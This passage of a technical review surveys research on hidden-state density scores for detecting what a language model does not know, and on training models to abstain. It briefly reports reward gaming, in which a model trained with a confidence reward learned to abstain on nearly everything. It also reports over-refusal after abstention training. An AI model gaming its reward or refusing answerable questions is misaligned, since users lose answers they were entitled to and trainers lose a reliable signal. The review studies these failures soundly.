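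*Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) instead measures the distance between the hidden states of a prompt and those of the response, in systems that supply the model with retrieved documents. A large distance suggests that the response does not follow the documents. A response can follow them whether or not the model already knew the facts, so this method does not test for knowledge gaps either.

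No one appears to have published a test of whether typicality, nearest-neighbour distances or learned densities on a language model's own activations can identify facts it lacks. In *Hallucination Detection*, Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025) came closest in their choice of questions, asking Llama 2 and Llama 3 about 64 events that took place after Llama 2's training data ended but before Llama 3's did. But they used a separate language model, BERT, to convert keywords from the answers into vectors, and estimated the density of the distances between those vectors. Their detector labelled 66% of answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

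But the experiment counted every answer from Llama 2 as a hallucination and every answer from Llama 3 as genuine. The detector could therefore have reached 66% by recognising the two models' writing styles, without detecting any missing knowledge. A fairer test would compare one model's answers about events before and after its training data ended, with people checking which answers were right.

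## Wrong answers about familiar subjects

A model can have learned a lot about a famous person and still answer a question about them wrongly. Questions about thousands of people it knows nothing about may also all produce much the same hidden states. Either pattern would weaken the link between density and knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of both in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

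### Sorting wrong answers by what produced them

The paper's main example is Barack Obama, whose name often occurs near "Chicago" in training text. That association can help a model complete a true sentence about him, but it can also lead the model to produce an associated hallucination, such as that he was born in Chicago rather than Honolulu. (The paper's example of a true sentence is that he studied in Chicago, but he taught law there and studied elsewhere.) A model that has learned nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston might produce an unassociated hallucination, such as that she was born in Portland, simply because the sentence calls for a city.

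The examples only illustrate the idea. The real test questions asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and the researchers sorted the answers as follows:

1. Turn a fact from the database Wikidata into an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the father of [person] is", and have the model complete it.
2. Check the answer against the database.
3. Run the sentence again while blocking attention to the person's name. Attention is the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes later ones.
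4. Measure how much the model's probabilities for the next token change.
5. Label a wrong answer as associated if the change is larger than the average change for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

The measure in step 4 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, and M is their average, then:

JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence runs from 0, for no change, to 1. Suppose a model gives Obama's birthplace as Chicago with a probability of 80%, Honolulu with 10% and some other city with 10%. When his name is blocked, the probabilities become 10%, 10% and 80%. If the other cities are treated as one outcome, the divergence is 0.45. If blocking Brenda Johnston's name only lowers the probability of Portland from 20% to 10%, the divergence is 0.014.

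| Answers | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

About one in six of LLaMA's errors was associated. The exact share depends on a somewhat arbitrary threshold, which is the average influence of the person's name on correct answers. Some correct answers must fall below that average too, so an error can count as unassociated even if the name influenced it considerably.

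The sorting also doesn't test whether the model has learned the right fact, so an associated error can still be a knowledge gap. A model might say "Chicago" because it never learned where Obama was born, or because it learned that he was born in Honolulu but failed to recall it.

### Popular and obscure people

Cheang and colleagues used monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each person appeared in the training data. The table breaks down LLaMA's answers about people in the least and most popular of three groups.

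| People | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least known | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Best known | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Rarity was a good sign of ignorance in this test, since the model got almost everything wrong about the least-known people. But the model was still wrong about the best-known people nearly half the time, and 14 of those 48 errors (29%) were associated, compared with about 1% of its errors about the least-known people.

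These figures support a direct link between rarity and missing knowledge. But density scores also depend on rare subjects having sparse representations, and the hidden states suggest that they do not.

### When ignorance is the crowded region

Earlier research found that language models recall a fact in three stages. The early layers gather information about the subject at the tokens of its name, attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token of the sentence, and the upper layers extract the answer. Cheang and colleagues disrupted each stage in turn. Disruptions that strongly affected correct answers also strongly affected associated errors, but had much less effect on unassociated errors.

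This result follows partly from how the researchers labeled the errors. They defined associated errors as those that changed a lot when they blocked attention, so blocking attention was bound to affect those errors. They acknowledge this and treat the other two disruptions as independent confirmation, but these are only partly independent, because corrupting a name's hidden states also corrupts the information that attention would have carried.

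They then compared the hidden states at the last token of each sentence, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In LLaMA's early layers, the average similarity within each of the three groups was about 0.9. By layer 25 of 32, it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors.

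According to the researchers, a familiar name adds a lot of information specific to that person, which pushes the hidden states for different people apart. An unfamiliar name adds little, so the hidden states mostly reflect the wording that all the sentences share.

Cheang and colleagues did not fit a density to these hidden states, so the consequence for density scores is an inference. If we scale the hidden states to length 1 and the average similarity within a large group is c, their average squared distance from the group's centre is:

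1 − c

This gives 0.5 for unassociated errors and 0.8 for correct answers. Suppose each group were a Gaussian spread evenly over 100 directions. A typical unassociated error would then have a higher density within its own group than a typical correct answer has within its group, by a factor of:

(0.8/0.5)^(100/2) ≈ 16 billion

Ignorance would then be the crowded region, and knowledge the sparse one.

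Whether a density score would rate errors as more familiar than correct answers depends on the reference set. Unassociated errors made up 60% of LLaMA's answers, so a reference set of all its answers would have its centre near them. A reference set of correct answers might work much better. The silhouette coefficient, which is 1 for completely separate clusters and about 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.40 for unassociated errors against correct answers, so those errors would probably look distant from the correct answers. But it was 0.002 for associated errors against correct answers, so associated errors would look familiar with either reference set.

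The crowding may be less extreme in ordinary use, because the test used only four sentence templates and the representations of more varied questions would spread out more. If one template, such as the one for dates of birth, produced most of the unassociated errors, part of their similarity would reflect the type of question and not the missing knowledge.

### Detecting the two kinds of error

The researchers next tested how well various signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. They trained separate probes for each kind, using 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers each time. The table gives AUROCs for LLaMA.

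| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the person's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the name's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The results for Mistral were similar, with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.63 for the probe on the last token. Some of the difference comes from the sorting method, which selected associated errors for resembling correct answers in how much they depended on the name. But the method did not force answer probability down to chance. LLaMA assigned about the same probability to its associated errors as to its correct answers.

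An overall AUROC can hide this failure. When a test contains two kinds of error, a score's AUROC is the average of its AUROCs on each kind, weighted by how common they are. With 84% unassociated errors and 16% associated ones, answer probability would score:

0.84 × 0.86 + 0.16 × 0.49 = 0.80

This looks respectable even though the signal is useless for one error in six. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of error separately, and found that refusal training also generalized poorly to associated errors.

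The probes on hidden states did better than chance even on associated errors, so correct and incorrect recall are partly distinguishable. But the best probe trained with labels reaches only 0.69, so a distance computed on the same hidden states without labels is unlikely to do better.

### Recognizing a name

Two research groups have found more direct evidence that language models represent whether they recognize a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a few directions from a list of thousands. These directions are called features, and many of them correspond to a recognizable concept.

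"Do I Know This Entity?" tested language models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. An item counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. The paper then looked for features that were active on the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. The best features separated known from unknown names in all four categories. One was active for real titles such as "Yellow Submarine" and "12 Angry Men", and another for made-up ones such as "Turquoise Submarine" and "20 Angry Men".

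These features also affected whether the models answered. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made it refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown items, and even a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

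The unknown-name feature also reduced attention to the name in the parts of the model that retrieve facts. This fits the weak flow of information that Cheang and colleagues saw in unassociated errors. However, the interventions were strong, about twice the length of the hidden state, so they are better evidence of what these features can do than of how much they normally do.

A model can recognize a name and still lack the fact needed to answer a question. A player could count as known because the model gave the right team and birthplace, even if it could not give the player's date of birth. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked separately for features that predicted errors when a chat model answered rather than refused. The best feature detected errors with an AUROC of 0.732 and was also active in ordinary text about undisclosed or uncertain information.

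In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how recognition can cause a model to invent an answer. They studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku by building a more interpretable copy of its computations, then testing their conclusions on the original. They found "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. Michael Batkin was an unfamiliar name to the model, so when it was asked which sport he plays, these features stayed active and it declined to answer. When it was asked the same question about Michael Jordan, features for known names and answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and it answered "Basketball".

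The mechanism can misfire. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave the title of a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it said it could not confidently name one. Several of the known-name features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer that question too. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such errors as happening when Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person, and the recognition wrongly switches off its default "don't know" answer.

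The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive but incomplete. The researchers say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their interventions had to be very strong. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Michael Jordan.

If the account is broadly right, a familiarity score would be most misleading in cases like Karpathy's, because the familiar name that made the model answer would also give the question a safe score.

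### Facts that a model has but does not give

A model may also give a wrong answer when it has the right fact somewhere in its parameters. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (*Inside-Out*, 2025) tested for such hidden knowledge with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They measured how often different scores ranked a correct answer above a wrong one.

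The table shows one of the questions for Gemma 2 9B, which asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW also makes an engine with the same code.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe on hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
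| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer. The model's probability of writing each answer ranks three pairs correctly, asking the model to check each answer ranks five correctly, and the probe ranks all eight correctly.

Across the three models, the probe ranked answers an average of 40% better, in relative terms, than the best score based on outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the answers the models produced raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, because the models never produced many of the correct answers.

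These results are consistent with those of Cheang and colleagues, who compared hidden states at the end of different questions, before the model had written an answer. Gekhman and colleagues compared several answers to the same question after the model had processed each one. The hidden state at the end of a question could fail to show that the model is about to answer "Chicago" incorrectly, even if the hidden states after it processes "Chicago" and "Honolulu" differ in a way that helps identify the right answer.

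Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters about subjects of varying popularity and looked for the correct answer inside each model when it answered wrongly. They called an answer readable if its first token scored higher in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same type. One way to compute these scores is the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier hidden state.

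| Reading method | Share of failures with a readable correct answer |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% |
| Logit lens with a learned correction | 33–43% |
| Trained probe | 27–31% |
| All three methods agree | 10–16% |
| Control probe trained on random labels | 10–15% |

A random score would beat eight rivals one time in nine, or 11%, and the control probe did about that well. All three methods therefore found real information about the correct answer, but they often disagreed about which failures contained it. Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating readable information as a belief held by the model.

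The researchers also increased the correct token's score at the final layer to a level typical of successful answers. The model then chose the correct first token in 83% to 92% of failures, but completed the whole answer correctly in only about 31% to 38%. Readable failures were no easier to fix than unreadable ones. The intervention requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so it cannot show which facts the model could give by itself.

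Another of their experiments gives clearer evidence that a model can answer wrongly without lacking the fact. For each model, they found 18 to 45 cases in which it answered a question correctly in one format and wrongly in another. Copying a late hidden state from the successful run into the failed one recovered the first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the state came from a different question. The model's correct answer in one format shows, without a probe, that it could produce the fact.

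*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) makes a related distinction between facts that a model has encoded and facts that it knows. A model knows a fact, in this sense, if it can correctly answer many equivalent wordings of a question about it. The paper's subtitle calls recall "the bottleneck" for factual accuracy. If a model has encoded a fact but failed to recall it, another attempt might be better than abstaining with "I don't know".

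### Whether hidden states add anything to the question

A probe may predict a model's errors by recognizing hard questions, without detecting anything about the model's knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) distinguishes public information in a hidden state, such as the topic, from privileged information, such as whether the model's own recall succeeded. It tests which kind a probe uses by predicting one model's errors from another model's hidden states. If the other model's hidden states predict the errors as well as the model's own do, the probe is probably using public information.

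*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) found that simple probes on a small model could predict where a much larger model would be more confident about the next token. The probes also worked on new kinds of text. These results suggest that the probes could tell a lack of knowledge from inherent unpredictability, but they might have done so partly by recognizing the kinds of words that larger models tend to know.

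*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe of the hidden state with predictions based only on the prompt, including the question's difficulty category. The probe improved predictions of correctness by 2.4 percentage points overall. Among obscure items, where detecting ignorance should matter most, it did 2.5 points worse than the best prompt-based prediction. Both differences were within the variation between test splits.

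Probes that work on simple statements can also fail on a model's own answers. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated the original tests of SAPLMA, the probe on raw hidden states from the previous section. At the best layer of Llama 2 7B, SAPLMA classified simple statements as true or false with 83% accuracy. The researchers then tested it on the model's own answers to trivia questions that the model got right about half the time. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

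A fair comparison should also include the information in the visible answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten features of the answer's text predicted correctness at least as well as probes on hidden states. But the hidden states contained more information in one task, where the model had to judge whether an ant following a list of moves would end up at a given position. For short paths, the model's output scored 0.59 and a probe scored 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. For paths too long for the model to follow without writing out its steps, they scored 0.54 and 0.58.

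The choice of output score also affects how much knowledge seems to be hidden. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 labelled questions to find a direction that separates correct from wrong answers. This direction detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, versus 0.578 for the answer's probability. But Gekhman and colleagues found that asking a model to check an answer always worked better than using that probability, so part of this gap might disappear with a stronger output score. The direction also differed between kinds of task, and one learned from science questions did not transfer to questions about common misconceptions.

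The best evidence for hidden knowledge therefore comes from comparing answers to the same question. The topic and difficulty are the same for every candidate, so they cannot explain why a probe scores the right one higher. Abstention requires comparing different questions to decide which ones the model should answer, and the advantage of hidden states looks much smaller for that task. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked all the candidates correctly but gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, so a system that required 0.5 would have declined to answer.

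## Using density scores to train a model to abstain

Researchers usually teach a language model to abstain by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on a few thousand questions. They pair some questions with an answer and the rest with "I don't know", so they need a way to choose the response for each question. A density score could do this without anyone checking answers, but the model would also learn the score's mistakes.

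### Where the labels come from

Most methods for training a model to abstain check whether its answers are correct. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) describe a standard one, R-Tuning, in *Purging the Gray Zone*. The model answers a set of questions, and researchers compare its answers with reference answers. They then train it to give the correct answer to the questions it got right and to say "I don't know" to the ones it got wrong, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge. A stricter version samples ten answers to each question and keeps only the questions on which all ten were right or all ten were wrong.

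*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) shows why the labels matter. When the researchers trained a model to give correct answers it had not known, its accuracy on test questions was 43.0% if they stopped early and 38.8% if they trained to the end. When they replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model answered was 61.8% at both points, but it answered only 58.7% of questions at the early point and 55.6% at the end. That is about 36 and 34 correct answers per 100 questions, down from 43 and 39, so the model made fewer mistakes partly by giving up some correct answers.

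Another method needs no reference answers. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) labels a question "I don't know the answer" if the meanings of the model's sampled answers vary by more than a set amount. Otherwise, the training target is the model's own answer. In its simplest form, semantic entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of samples with each meaning. If seven of ten answers are "Albania" and three are "Skopje", the entropy is 0.61 nats. Ten answers with different meanings give 2.30, and ten with the same meaning give 0. A model that answers "Chicago" ten times when asked where Barack Obama was born would be trained to keep giving that wrong answer.

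A density label would use a distance instead of semantic entropy. A researcher could compute the distance with the Mahalanobis formula that *LM-Polygraph* applies to hidden states, then label the most distant questions or answers "I don't know" and leave the rest unchanged. But the formula does not determine how many to label. If a model knows 30% of the answers in one set of questions and 80% in another, labelling the most distant half would label too few in the first set and too many in the second. Finding the right share requires graded answers.

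No published study appears to have trained a model to abstain with density labels. The closest method is GeoDe, which An and colleagues introduce in the same paper. It works as follows:

1. Grade the model's answers to 10,000 questions and train a linear probe to predict from a hidden state whether the answer was correct.
2. For each remaining question, measure how far its hidden state lies from the probe's boundary between "known" and "unknown".
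3. Keep the 25% of questions that lie furthest from the boundary.
4. Train the model to answer those on the known side and to say "I don't know" to those on the unknown side.

This distance differs from a density score. Suppose that on some axis the boundary is at 0, known questions cluster around 3 and unknown ones around −3. A hidden state at 20 is far from both clusters, so a density score would mark it as highly unfamiliar, but GeoDe would classify it as an especially clear case of knowledge because it is far from the boundary on the known side.

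To measure success, An and colleagues use a reliability score, which is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering and one for abstaining. Suppose a model originally got 60 of 100 questions right. After training, it still answers 45 of those correctly, gets five wrong and declines ten. Of the 40 it originally got wrong, it declines 25 and answers 15 wrongly. Its F1 is 0.72 for answering and 0.67 for abstaining, so its reliability is 0.69, or 69 on the scale in the table below.

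The table shows reliability for Llama 3 8B after training on TriviaQA. The middle row uses the probe's predictions as labels but keeps questions near the boundary. In the last two rows, the probe uses the hidden state just before the model starts its answer. R-Tuning uses no hidden states.

| Labels | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
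| Probe predictions | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| GeoDe | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |

Removing ambiguous questions evidently helps. With another model, Qwen3-8B, reliability on TriviaQA was 77.6 after training on the questions furthest from the boundary and 73.2 after training on those nearest to it. But the stricter version of R-Tuning, which uses only repeated answers, reached 76.2, so most of the benefit did not require hidden states. GeoDe also needs graded answers to train its probe, so its results are little evidence about labels based on density alone.

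### Refusal training on two kinds of error

Cheang and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions it would otherwise get wrong. They used correctness labels to train one model on unassociated errors and another on associated errors. Each training set paired 1,000 questions of one error type with refusals, and 1,000 correctly answered questions with their original answers. They then tested each model on 200 new questions from each group.

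After training on unassociated errors, LLaMA-3-8B refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It was no more likely to refuse the latter than questions it had originally answered correctly, of which it refused 29.5%.

Training directly on associated errors hardly helped. The model refused 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones. The researchers attribute this to associated errors lacking a common pattern for the model to learn, whereas unassociated errors have one because their hidden states are crowded together.

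The effect on users depends on what they ask. For the best-known people in the dataset, 52% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. If the first model's refusal rates held for these people, it would answer about 53 of 100 questions, and 69% of those answers would be correct, up from 52%. But the number of correct answers would fall from 52 to about 37. About ten of the 16 remaining errors would be associated.

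The training runs were small and lasted one pass through the data, and longer training or a larger model might do better. But the labels in this experiment came from checked answers, and labels from a density score would be less accurate.

### A worked example of density labels

We can apply a hypothetical density score to Cheang and colleagues' full set of LLaMA answers to see what a model might learn from such labels. We assume that the score flags 85% of unassociated errors, 20% of associated errors and 10% of correct answers. The training target is "I don't know" for flagged questions and the model's own answer for the others.

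| LLaMA's original answer | Number | Assumed flag rate | Taught as "I don't know" | Kept as answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 10% | 351 | 3,155 |
| Associated error | 1,406 | 20% | 281 | 1,125 |
| Unassociated error | 7,381 | 85% | 6,274 | 1,107 |
| Total | 12,293 | | 6,906 | 5,387 |

The refusals would be fairly accurate, since the model had answered only 351 of those 6,906 questions (5%) correctly. But 2,232 of the 5,387 examples kept as answers (41%) are wrong, and training on them would teach the model to repeat those errors.

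At the same flag rates, the model would keep 63 of every 100 answers about the best-known people. About 47 of these would be correct, 11 would be associated errors and 5 would be unassociated errors, so 26% of the kept answers would be wrong. Most of the remaining errors would be associated because the score misses so many errors of that type.

Replacing the wrong answers with correct ones would not fix the method, because it would train the model on facts it does not know, which lowered accuracy in the fine-tuning experiment described above. Anyone who has the correct answers can also label the questions by correctness, without using density. Keeping only the questions with the most extreme scores, as GeoDe does, might remove some mislabelled examples, but associated errors would remain if their hidden states looked just like those of correct answers.

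The assumed flag rates are also optimistic. For a detector with only this one threshold, they would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.88 for unassociated errors and 0.55 for associated ones. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.50 on short factual questions in the earlier comparison. Training with a score that flagged the same total number of questions at random would teach the model to refuse about 1,970 questions that it had answered correctly, and 71% of the kept answers would be wrong.

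### Rewarding confidence

Instead of fixed labels, researchers can use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, had a model write "sure" or "unsure" after each answer and treated "unsure" as abstaining. The reward works as follows:

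1. Sample ten answers to a question and group those that have the same meaning.
2. Give a confidence reward to each answer marked "sure" in a group of five or more, and to each answer marked "unsure" in a smaller group.
3. Give a separate reward to each correct answer.

Suppose a model answers "Albania" seven times and "Skopje" three times when asked where Mother Teresa was born. The confidence reward trains the model to be sure of "Albania" and unsure of "Skopje". Only the accuracy reward favours the correct answer, Skopje, and it requires a reference answer.

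An and Xu trained Llama 3 8B on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank factual questions, and tested it on three other datasets as well. The table gives the same reliability score as before.

| Method | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with example refusals, no training | 63.2 | 44.5 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning on semantic entropy labels | 76.6 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
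| Reinforcement learning with semantic entropy | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| An and Xu's reward | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

R-Tuning did best on the dataset used for training, but on Natural Questions and SciQ it did worse than prompting the untrained model. On TriviaQA, it reduced the share of questions the model answered correctly from 68.4% to 26.3%. Even training on labels from checked answers can therefore make a model refuse far too often on questions from other datasets.

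An and Xu's reward transferred much better. They attribute this to the reward scoring each answer separately, whereas semantic entropy gives one value for all ten answers. But the accuracy reward may also have contributed, because the share of ParaRel questions the model answered correctly rose from 48.8% to 59.4%.

When the researchers removed the accuracy reward in an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the model learned to abstain on almost everything. A model can earn the full confidence reward by giving ten different wrong answers and marking them all "unsure", which is easier than learning facts. A score used as a reward may stop tracking what it originally measured, because training favours anything that raises the score.

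The published method closest to a density reward is *RLFR* (2025), which trains models to reason, not to abstain. It fits a flow to a model's hidden states and bases a reward on how far new states deviate from that flow, which the paper connects to likelihood. It adds this reward to one for answers that a program can check, and updates the flow during training. A density reward for abstention would probably need similar updates, because training changes the hidden states and would make a reference distribution fitted beforehand outdated.

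### Abstention caused by wording

A model can say "I don't know" more often without getting better at recognising what it doesn't know. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models logic problems asking whether a conclusion was true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose it for 34.5% of questions, although the correct answer was always true or false.

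The researchers then replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose these words almost as often as "Unknown", and one model wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The extra option had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option and re-asked the questions on which the models had chosen it, the models got about 66% right. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could have answered these questions. But guessing would give 50%, so a model could reach 66% by solving about a third of the questions and guessing the rest. Much of the abstention may therefore have reflected real difficulty. The models also chose "Unknown" more often on problems that took more steps, and much more often on problems where it was the right answer.

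Instructions can have an even stronger effect. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and told them to say "I don't know" when uncertain. With this instruction, Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions, and GPT-5 mini's answer rate fell from 97% to 29%.

Zong and colleagues asked the models for a best guess after every abstention, to check whether they were abstaining on questions they would have answered wrongly. Counting these guesses as answers, GPT-5 mini had abstained on 88% of the questions it got wrong, but also on 53% of those it got right. The difference of 35 percentage points measures how well its abstentions targeted errors. A model that abstained at random would have a difference of zero, however often it abstained.

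Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models adjust to a stated standard of certainty. In the prompt, Moon told each model that it would earn t points for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above t. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions.

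With t, the required certainty, set to 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

Moon also tried to train this ability into OLMo 3 7B. The labels came from P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct when asked to check it, recalibrated with graded answers. The training prompts used thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.75, the trained model answered 1% of questions, but it answered 93% to 94% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt.

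A control experiment suggests that the model had not learned much about its own knowledge either. Moon trained another copy on labels from a different model, and that copy was about as good at choosing which questions to answer. Moon concludes that the first copy had learned which questions are generally difficult. A smaller test with Qwen2.5-7B was more encouraging, since the model's own labels worked better than another model's. Density labels could have the same problem as OLMo's labels if they mainly reflected a question's topic or form.

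### Detecting a problem and answering anyway

A model may recognise that a question lacks necessary information and still answer it. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. Some questions left out necessary information, such as a quantity in a maths problem or key symptoms in a medical case. A second language model read the reasoning to check whether the first had noticed the missing information.

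DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B identified the problem in 45.3% of these questions but abstained on only 18.6%. In the other cases where it identified the problem, it still gave an unsupported answer.

The researchers tried two kinds of training. The simpler one used reinforcement learning to reward the model for abstaining on incomplete questions and correctly answering complete ones, and to penalize it for abstaining on complete ones. Their main method, Judge-Then-Solve, also required the model to label each question as answerable or unanswerable before trying to solve it. If the model labelled a question unanswerable, it had to abstain without trying to solve it. Extra rewards trained the model to make its final response match the label.

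| Model and training | Noticed missing information | Abstained | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, before training | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, simple reward | 64.7% | 52.7% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, before training | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, simple reward | 69.4% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

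Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminated the gap between detecting missing information and abstaining, but it lowered accuracy on complete questions by about four to five percentage points. Qwen3-30B still failed to detect missing information in 27% of incomplete questions, and a rule for acting on a judgement cannot help in those cases.

These models detected gaps in the question rather than in their own knowledge, but a model trained with density scores could likewise detect a gap in its knowledge and still answer. Finding a reliable sign of ignorance in its hidden states would not show that the model already uses it to decide whether to answer.

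A system can avoid this problem by leaving the model unchanged and withholding answers whose uncertainty score is too high. This filter follows its threshold exactly, but the threshold may not suit new questions. Moon applied such a filter to recalibrated P(True) scores. With t at 0.75, a filter calibrated on TriviaQA and used on PopQA earned fewer points than abstaining on every question. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) shows how to cap the error rate with any uncertainty score, but the cap is guaranteed only if new questions resemble the graded ones used for calibration.

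### Uses that remain defensible

Density scores can still be useful when a false alarm does little harm and nobody treats the score as a measure of knowledge. The simplest use is flagging a change of domain. If a hospital has tested a model on radiology reports and starts receiving legal letters, low density scores relative to those reports could alert staff that their test results may no longer apply. The model might still handle the letters well, so the alert should lead to new tests rather than automatic refusals.

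A system could also use a density score to decide when to search for documents before answering. At the flag rates assumed in the labelling example, it would run about 37 searches for every 100 questions about the best-known people. These would cover 32 of the 48 errors, and only about five would be for questions the model could already answer. If the score supplied training labels instead, the model would be trained to refuse those five questions. But the system would skip the search for 11 of the 14 associated errors. Cheang and colleagues recommend adding retrieval or fact-checking because hidden states alone are not reliable enough. For well-known subjects, it may be better to search regardless of the score.

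Finally, density can be one of several inputs to a model that predicts errors. In the earlier experiments on token distances, this worked well when the training questions resembled the test questions. Training this model requires graded answers, which can also be used to check whether density improves the predictions.

Before relying on a density score for any of these purposes, developers should run four tests:

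| Test | How to run it | Result that should rule the score out |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence-probability baseline | Compare decisions made with sequence probability alone and with density added | Density adds no improvement |
| Length control | Compare inputs or answers of similar length within the same task | The advantage disappears |
| Associated errors scored separately | Sort the errors by kind and report an AUROC for each | The score is near or below 0.5 on associated errors that the system needs to catch |
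| Unseen task | Fix the reference set, direction and threshold, then test on a task that had no part in choosing them | The score reverses or does no better than the baseline |

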